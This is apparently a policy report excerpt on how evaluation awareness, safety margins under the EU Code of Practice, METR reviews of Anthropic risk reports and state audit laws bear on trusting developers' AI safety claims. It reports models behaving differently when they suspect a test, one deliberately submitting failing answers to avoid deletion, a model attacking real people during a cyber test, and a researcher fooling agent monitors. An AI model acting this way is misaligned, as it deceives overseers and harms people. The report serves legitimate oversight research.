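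The 96% measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often this changed its behaviour. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behaviour more directly in its own audits of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that examine a model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post by cheema (2026), reports that 43% of transcripts scored high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate in the system card of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

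One informal experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

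Awareness of being tested can also lower a model's capability score. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes a 2025 chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but submitted answers that earned a failing score. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in a similar test by the evaluation company Apollo Research, even though its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness in 52% of samples.

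Models do not always try to look safe when they suspect a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models at OpenAI handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests.

The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose for the test changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether that purpose was correct. A regulator who assumed that awareness of being tested always makes a model look better would have adjusted these results in the wrong direction.

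A model may also behave worse because it believes nobody real will suffer. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

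Evaluation awareness biases a test result whenever it changes the model's behavior, and the direction of the bias depends on the model and the test. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not, and another model has the reverse rates. If both suspect a test in 96% of test cases but in only 10% of real ones, the test will understate how often the first model misbehaves in real use and overstate it for the second.

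| | Careful when it suspects a test | Reckless when it suspects a test |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour when it suspects a test | 1% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour when it does not | 10% | 1% |
| Rate measured in the test | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| Rate in real use | 9.1% | 1.9% |

The test makes the first model look much safer than it is and the second look much more dangerous than it is. Regulators can't correct either result from the 96% figure alone, because the correction also depends on how each model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

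An independent tester would get the same misleading rates if the model also recognised the independent test. The model may recognise a test from clues in the task, such as an implausible situation or an obvious temptation, and changing the tester does not remove those clues. In that case, agreement between the two testers does not justify a smaller discount.

Outside evaluators may also have more trouble noticing when a model recognizes a test. Anthropic described Mythos 5's awareness of evaluations as "significant, and not always verbalized", so a tester who reads only the model's written reasoning will miss some of it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. This would help them detect awareness, but to measure its effect they would also need evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Hsu and Arnesen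 could compare their tests with records of real use, which outside evaluators seldom have.

### How large is the typical error?

None of the comparisons above is a paired test between a developer and an outsider. UK AISI varied its own budget, METR rescored its own runs, and peralice changed one line of a prompt. OpenAI's and SecureBio's tests of Astra's safeguards come closer, but the two tests used different requests.

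Few paired tests are public, partly because outsiders often cannot reproduce a developer's tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that some headline results depend on internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic does not offer to the public. It adds that such practices are common in the industry and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about some aspects of its tests.

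Access also varies between releases. Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos 5.2 before release but had declined to do so for Mythos 5.1, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Carbon researchers could estimate how many credits were real because they had outside evidence on more than 2,000 projects. The public evidence on AI shows that errors can be large enough to change a verdict, but it comes from a few models and tests that researchers often chose because they expected a problem. It therefore doesn't show how large a typical error is, and any formula that uses paired tests to correct a developer's figure will need many more such tests.

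## The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The EU already asks developers to discount their own safety results. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Code does not set the size of the margin. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025.

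### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale dangers specific to such models. The Code requires every signatory to consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

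The Act is binding, and the Code is one way to comply with it. Developers can use other methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But the Code also informs how the Commission judges those methods, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. The Code's opening objectives state that even following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

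By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The experts who led the drafting assumed the systemic-risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

### A duty to discount one's own results

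Measure 4.1 of the Code sets out how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, levels of capability much like the thresholds in earlier examples. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to judge the risk, and applies them with a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, it may develop, release or use the model only if the risks pass this test. If they do not, it must take steps such as restricting or withholding the model, and must also add protections and reassess the risks.

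The margin has to allow for several ways the assessment could be wrong. The model may become more capable after the test. The test may have failed to draw out the model's full capabilities, as happened when evaluators gave models too few tokens. Users may get around the safeguards, or someone may switch them off, as Anthropic did by accident on its feedback platforms.

The Code also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Judging that accuracy requires a track record, like the one researchers eventually compiled for carbon credits. If a developer's earlier biology scores had risen by 8 points on average when others tested the models more thoroughly, the developer would have good reason to add at least 8 points to its next score. But the Code does not specify whose assessments count as similar or how to measure their accuracy, and there are few public paired tests to provide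 the figures.

The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so the developer chooses its size, and that choice can determine whether a model crosses a risk threshold. For example, Astra's raw score on OpenAI's laboratory-knowledge test was 63%, and the threshold was 80%. A margin of 20 points would have put Astra over the threshold but a margin of 10 would not, and a developer could defend either as appropriate.

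A safety margin can't always be added as points, because Measure 3.4 lets developers express a risk estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". For those estimates, a margin could mean treating the risk as one level higher, but the Code does not require that either.

The Code also doesn't clearly require a developer to fix the size of the margin before it sees the results. The developer must describe its method for judging risks in its safety framework, but it can finalise the framework as late as two weeks before release. By then it may have most of its scores, and it could choose a 10-point margin because it knows the model would fail with a 20-point one. Forest project owners had the same freedom when they picked a reference region.

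### Margins that developers have stated

Outsiders rarely see the margins that developers report under the Code. Developers send the full report to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, and publish at most a summary. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level but need not state the margin. The nearest public equivalents are adjustments in system cards and risk reports.

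| Adjustment | Number or judgement | Error it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers | Number: 63% became 90% | Refusals that hide knowledge |
| OpenAI treated Astra as "High" in biology as a precaution | Judgement | Uncertainty about what the tests show |
| Anthropic raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" | Judgement | A gap in safeguards, and others not yet found |

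OpenAI's adjustment for refusals is the only calculation that an outsider can repeat, but it accounts for only one cause of error. A model that never refused would get no adjustment, even if weak prompts or poor tools had lowered its score.

The other two adjustments cover more kinds of error, but outsiders cannot tell how large they are. Treating Astra as "High" was a cautious default. The stronger safeguards applied whatever the true score was, so the exact margin did not matter. Anthropic made its change after the event, and the words "very low" and "low" do not show how much extra risk the company was allowing for.

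### What the AI Office can check

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report.

Measure 7.3 requires the developer to provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and to explain how it ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's abilities. This should make it harder to report only the most convenient runs. The developer must also compare the risks that remain with safeguards in place to those of the fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much the case for release depends on the safeguards.

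For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples are enough to reveal a common fault, such as a broken tool that ruins half the attempts, but usually too few to reveal a rare one.

| Share of attempts with the fault | Chance that five samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
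| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, and its staff would need one to look for anything uncommon. Even a larger sample cannot reveal a harmful task that the developer never tested.

Under Measure 7.4, developers also provide any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

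The AI Office gets much more than the public does, and it gets the report unredacted unless national security laws require redactions. But the developer doesn't have to supply the report until release, so the Office may have no chance to question the margin beforehand. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the developer provides an interim version, which must include the justification and the margins but need not include the test results behind them.

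### When an outsider must test the model

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model as well, with two exceptions. The Code defines independent evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This definition is stricter on paper than the carbon market's rules, but the developer still chooses the evaluator and only has to explain its choice. The definition also doesn't specify how much paid work would make an evaluator financially dependent.

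The Code addresses the shortages of time and access that often weaken outside tests. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and it requires adequate computing budgets and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

One exception applies when a developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot find one. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. In effect, the Code requires a larger discount on a result that no outsider has checked, though again it gives no figure.

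The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment under the Code or have been on the market before the Code's publication, and the developer must know it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions in Appendix 2:

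- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The exemption saves effort on small updates and lets scarce evaluators concentrate on models that are new in some important way. Its weakness is that the developer's own scores determine whether an outsider has to check them. The comparison may still be fair if the developer under-elicits both models equally, but if the new model needs different tools to reach its full ability, it may score no higher even though it is more capable.

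Small gains could also accumulate. An exempt model can apparently serve as the next reference model once it has completed the rest of the assessment. Five updates that each added 2 points would then raise a score by 10 points without an outside test if the developer judged each update immaterial. The developer also chooses the "sufficiently wide safety margin" that the Code calls for in these comparisons to cover measurement error and missing information.

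### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. It can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

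The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's lead drafters had wanted 100 in the Office's safety unit.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. In November it asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

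Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Its legal position is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Officials may argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

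These cases could show how the Commission judges a risk assessment that turned out to be wrong, but they started from visible incidents, and a margin that is too small may not cause one. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission could not fine a developer merely for choosing a small margin. It would have to show that the developer had failed to meet its duties under the Act.

### Should the EU set a default figure?

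The best reason to leave the margin unspecified is that risks and tests differ so much. A margin of 59%, the largest gain UK AISI got from a bigger token budget, would flag any score above about 50% on a test with an 80% threshold. That might be sensible for a long hacking task but too strict for a multiple-choice test on which extra tokens may raise scores little.

The science is also changing quickly. A figure chosen in July 2025 would have come before much of the evidence on how these tests fail, and the drafters suggested reviewing the Code only about every two years. A default figure could also discourage better measurement, as it did in the CDM's lighting projects.

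However, an open margin lets developers choose its size, and they gain from a small one. It also makes developers hard to compare, which is already a problem in biology, where GovAI finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats all differ. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

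Martino Lena proposes a compromise: a public taxonomy that would make developers' safety choices visible without dictating them. An unusually small margin would be easier to spot, but the AI Office would still have to argue that it was inappropriate. A default margin would instead require developers to justify going below it, which matters because the office has so few evaluators.

The EU could set defaults for particular errors instead of a single figure for every risk. Developers would count refusals as correct answers and use the unfavourable end of the sampling range unless they had evidence for something milder. The EU could also require them to state their margin before testing begins, so that they couldn't fit it to the score.

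The Commission may not need to rewrite the Code to do this. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different commitment, on who manages risk inside a company, and provides a detailed checklist. A similar document could suggest defaults for Measure 4.1. A default for evaluation awareness would not be useful until researchers know whether it leads a given test to overstate or understate a given model's risk.

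## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The EU's Code tells developers to consider how accurate similar assessments have been. Reviews by METR, the nonprofit that estimates models' time horizons, could help with this. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments that its models posed little risk of catastrophe.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | METR on the claim | METR on the evidence |
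|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions | Agreed | Mostly adequate |
| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions | Agreed | Several weak points |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, some internal monitoring results | Agreed | Inadequate |
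| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models | Internal version of the report only | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research, warning threshold not crossed | Private version of the report, extensive internal data | Agreed on the risk, but thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed | Much of it open to more than one interpretation |

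METR never rejected Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk, but its opinion of the evidence varied a great deal.

### A checklist that exposed a wrong answer

Anthropic's first risk report was a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered, such as a model hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

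Developers look for hidden intentions partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm, as part of a checklist of assumptions, that it had not trained the model in this way. Anthropic first replied that any training pressure of this kind was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

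METR wanted to test Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed to interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models. Even with good access, METR relied mostly on what Anthropic told it.

An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR still thought it possible, though unlikely, that Opus 4 could pursue harmful goals or recognise a test without writing anything about it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

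In March and May 2026, METR reviewed both an original and a revised version of Anthropic's argument, and recommended that readers use its review of the original. Anthropic's revisions improved the published report, but they also made it poor evidence of how well the company does without outside help. A regulator deciding how far to trust the next unreviewed report would learn more from the first draft.

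The March review covered the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

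### A survey of 16 employees

The May review covered a different danger, that AI could automate scientific research, including the research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report found a very low risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of its entry-level researchers.

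Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests could no longer establish this, because its models had reached the top of the scale. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects to the answer options in an employee survey that Anthropic used to support a claim of very low risk. The lowest probability on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if every employee had chosen that option, the result would have been compatible with any probability below 50%.

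METR thought the survey's wording could also lead employees to understate what the model could do. The title named the capability level in question, and staff read in the opening line that Anthropic would use the results to rule that level in or out. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people judge AI's effect on their work accurately, because of its own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity.

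Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though it thought this person had clearly been answering a different one. Anthropic still wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, counting the missing answer as a no.

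| | Below 50% | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First responses | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As the report presented them | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Following up only with people who gave unwelcome answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. Suppose four of 16 employees think a model meets the threshold. Two of them misread the question and answer "unlikely", while two of the other 12 misread it and answer "likely". The mistakes cancel out, so the survey still shows the correct count of four. If the company then follows up only with the four who answered "likely", the two who misread the question correct themselves and the count falls to two. Following up with all 16 would have kept it at four.

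METR rated the follow-ups a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also considered 16 responses a small sample, but a larger sample would not have fixed the wording or the missing options.

Anthropic's argument had gaps that a survey could not fill. If a model ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research, it would not have fully automated the work, but it could speed up AI progress enormously. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields, such as biology, without explaining why AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

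METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and offering an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking measures that might reveal a change earlier, such as research spending and the efficiency of AI algorithms.

### When the conclusion is right and the evidence is weak

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It writes that it "would likely disagree" if it had only the evidence in the original report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 helped persuade it, as did the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of science during months of public use. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal results, which METR found helpful but not sufficient without the outside evidence.

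METR had therefore made separate judgements about the model and the report. Discounting a developer's conclusion means treating the model as more dangerous than the developer says it is, whereas a regulator who discounts the evidence gives the developer's method less weight, even if its answer is correct.

The difference matters most when a regulator assesses the next model. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. A staff survey clears all the safe models but also 80% of the dangerous ones. Outside tests and months of public use together clear all the safe models and only 5% of the dangerous ones. Suppose also that errors in the two kinds of evidence are independent.

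| Evidence available | Safe models cleared | Dangerous models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 900 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Outside evidence only | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Both | 900 | 4 | 0.4% |

With both kinds of evidence, a regulator could reasonably accept that the risk from a cleared model is low. But the survey contributed almost nothing to that result. If the regulator took the agreement as proof that the survey worked, and cleared the next model on a survey alone, the chance that the model was dangerous would be 8.2%, about 20 times as high. Evidence from months of public use isn't available when a regulator is deciding whether to allow a model's release.

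The opposite mistake would be to restrict Opus 4.6 because the survey was weak, even though other evidence suggests the model is safe. A regulator needs the judgement about the conclusion to decide what to do with the current model, and the judgement about the evidence to decide what to demand for the next one.

A single discount cannot account for differences in the evidence behind each claim. If a regulator read every "very low" as "low", it would treat the October 2025 and May 2026 claims alike, although METR found the evidence mostly adequate for one and inadequate for the other. Anthropic would also get no credit from the regulator for replacing its survey with better evidence.

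METR's grades partly mix the two judgements. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is likely to affect the report's key conclusion, and it graded no issue critical in May. But METR says that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues critical if Anthropic could not supply enough. The grades therefore make the report look stronger than it was on its own. A regulator could avoid this by asking reviewers to grade a report twice, once on its own evidence and once on everything they know.

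### Agreement that depends on limited capabilities

In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its "low" risk rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from less pervasive misalignment.

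Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed this argument for METR in October, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

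An agreement of this kind can quickly become outdated, because the main reason for thinking the risk low is weaker if a new model has greater abilities but the same training and safeguards. Abilities were already rising during the period the August report covered. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic staff were heavily using an unreleased system, Model 2, which the company described as noticeably better than Claude Mythos 5 at many internal tasks.

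METR's November review returned to automated research. Anthropic had set a threshold to warn that AI was speeding up its own development. SiliconANGLE quotes this threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

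The two findings are compatible, because an early warning should come before the risk is high. They can also follow from the same data. If a developer estimates that its research is moving 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, give or take 30%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.2. An outsider can then say that a doubling is plausible, even though the developer's best estimate is below two.

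Which of them prevails depends on whether the developer or the regulator has the burden of proof, because 1.7 is neither low enough to show that the developer is below the threshold nor high enough to show that it is above it. A regulator who asked only whether the risk was low would never reach this question, even though thresholds exist to trigger action before it is too late.

METR's reviews also arrived late for anyone deciding on a release. The November review appeared almost four months after the date it assessed. The May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had introduced in April.

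### Anthropic's power over what METR published

Anthropic had some control over what METR could publish, and its rights changed over time. In October 2025, Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a nondisclosure agreement. METR had an informal understanding that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes to the text.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's May 2026 review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic could also veto the whole review, a right METR hoped to remove from future agreements. Anthropic used neither right. It still had a veto over the October review and could redact any part of it, but again made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

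By November, METR described only a right for Anthropic to redact non-public information. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

A developer's veto over publication can bias the published reviews even if the developer never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a verdict to get it published. Outsiders also cannot easily count the reviews a developer has blocked. Anthropic reduced the second problem in May by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it was never published.

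Alongside the November review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence in the study that METR had found most informative about risk, so readers cannot fully judge whether the evidence supports METR's published conclusions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. The study of how humans might lose control of AI is young, Cotra writes, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Another expert could therefore reach a different view from the same material. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

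Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, particularly when the danger under review is AI development moving too fast. But it is a reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, not from a regulator who can read it in confidence.

### How much five agreements can prove

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall view of the risk all five times. Anthropic may be a careful judge of its own models, METR may be too lenient, or the risks may have been so low that almost any assessor would have reached the same conclusion. The record doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because nobody knows the true risk.

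The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk was very low. If each of five models had a 1% chance of causing one, which few people would call very low, there would be a 95% chance that none of them did. Carbon researchers could go back and measure how much forest was still standing, but an AI regulator has no comparable way to score a forecast of a rare disaster.

METR's factual corrections are firmer because Anthropic supplied the information behind them. Anthropic had described training pressure as negligible when it might not have been, and had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also noticed that the February report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements that staff were asked to imagine, which slightly overstated the survey's result. All three errors made the models look safer.

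Three errors are too few to establish a typical bias, and a reviewer looking for overconfidence may overlook mistakes in the other direction. But METR found each error by comparing Anthropic's first answer or published wording with further details, which suggests that a regulator should ask for the material behind a summary.

The record also comes from a single reviewer, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) disputes that reviewer's independence. It covers only Anthropic, which publishes more than most developers and agreed to these reviews. Developers that disclose less may make larger or different errors, so a regulator could not apply a correction based on Anthropic's record to them.

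METR has also evaluated OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In May 2026 it published a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. The study concerns rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company but outside its control. METR reports that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the four companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

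The study shows that four competing developers were willing to take part in the same outside assessment. But METR assessed the risk directly instead of checking a risk report that each company had already written, so the study cannot show whether Google, Meta or OpenAI overstates the safety of its models more or less than Anthropic does.

In one test from this work, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. METR (2026) reports that the researcher needed only modest effort to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. Here too the safeguard was weaker than the conclusion might suggest, and the conclusion would be less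 reassuring if a model could plan an attack without writing down its reasoning.

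## Outside auditors for AI developers, by law and by agreement

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed. American states, the White House and developers are now setting up more regular checks. Five arrangements were in force or agreed by early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Outside check | Who arranges it | Binding? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Government bodies can verify developers' claims | State | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
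| New York's RAISE Act | No audit required | Not applicable | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Developer | Yes | Audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | External auditor | Developer | No | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| METR at Anthropic | Embedded team of six | Anthropic | No | Announced October 2026 |

### One compulsory audit among three state laws

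California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. California already requires developers to publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. A developer with weak tests could apparently meet these requirements by describing the tests honestly.

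Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, adds in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the law has rules on accessing, retaining and publishing the audit results. The developer must get the audit, so it will presumably choose and pay the auditor, as carbon project owners do.

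The coalition expects auditors to check that a developer follows its safety protocols and the law. These checks are useful, but the auditor, like a carbon verifier, would accept the existing rules, including any threshold the developer had weakened.

An annual audit also works better for checking a company's practices than for checking its models. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 between April and November 2026, so an auditor who examined one model closely could finish after the company had replaced it.

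The coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books, but Enron's failure was public and unmistakable. Most of the carbon verifiers that approved over-credited projects stayed in business, and a lenient AI auditor could also stay in business for years if no disaster exposed its mistakes.

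States are also deciding who may work as an AI auditor. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a way to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers against safety standards. The coalition reports that a California law, AB 1405, has created a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits.

Sources disagree about a second California bill, SB 813. The coalition says lawmakers enacted it and that it asks a state agency to convene groups to write standards for verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, says the bill failed. The essay describes a version that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards.

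### Six companies promise to hire auditors

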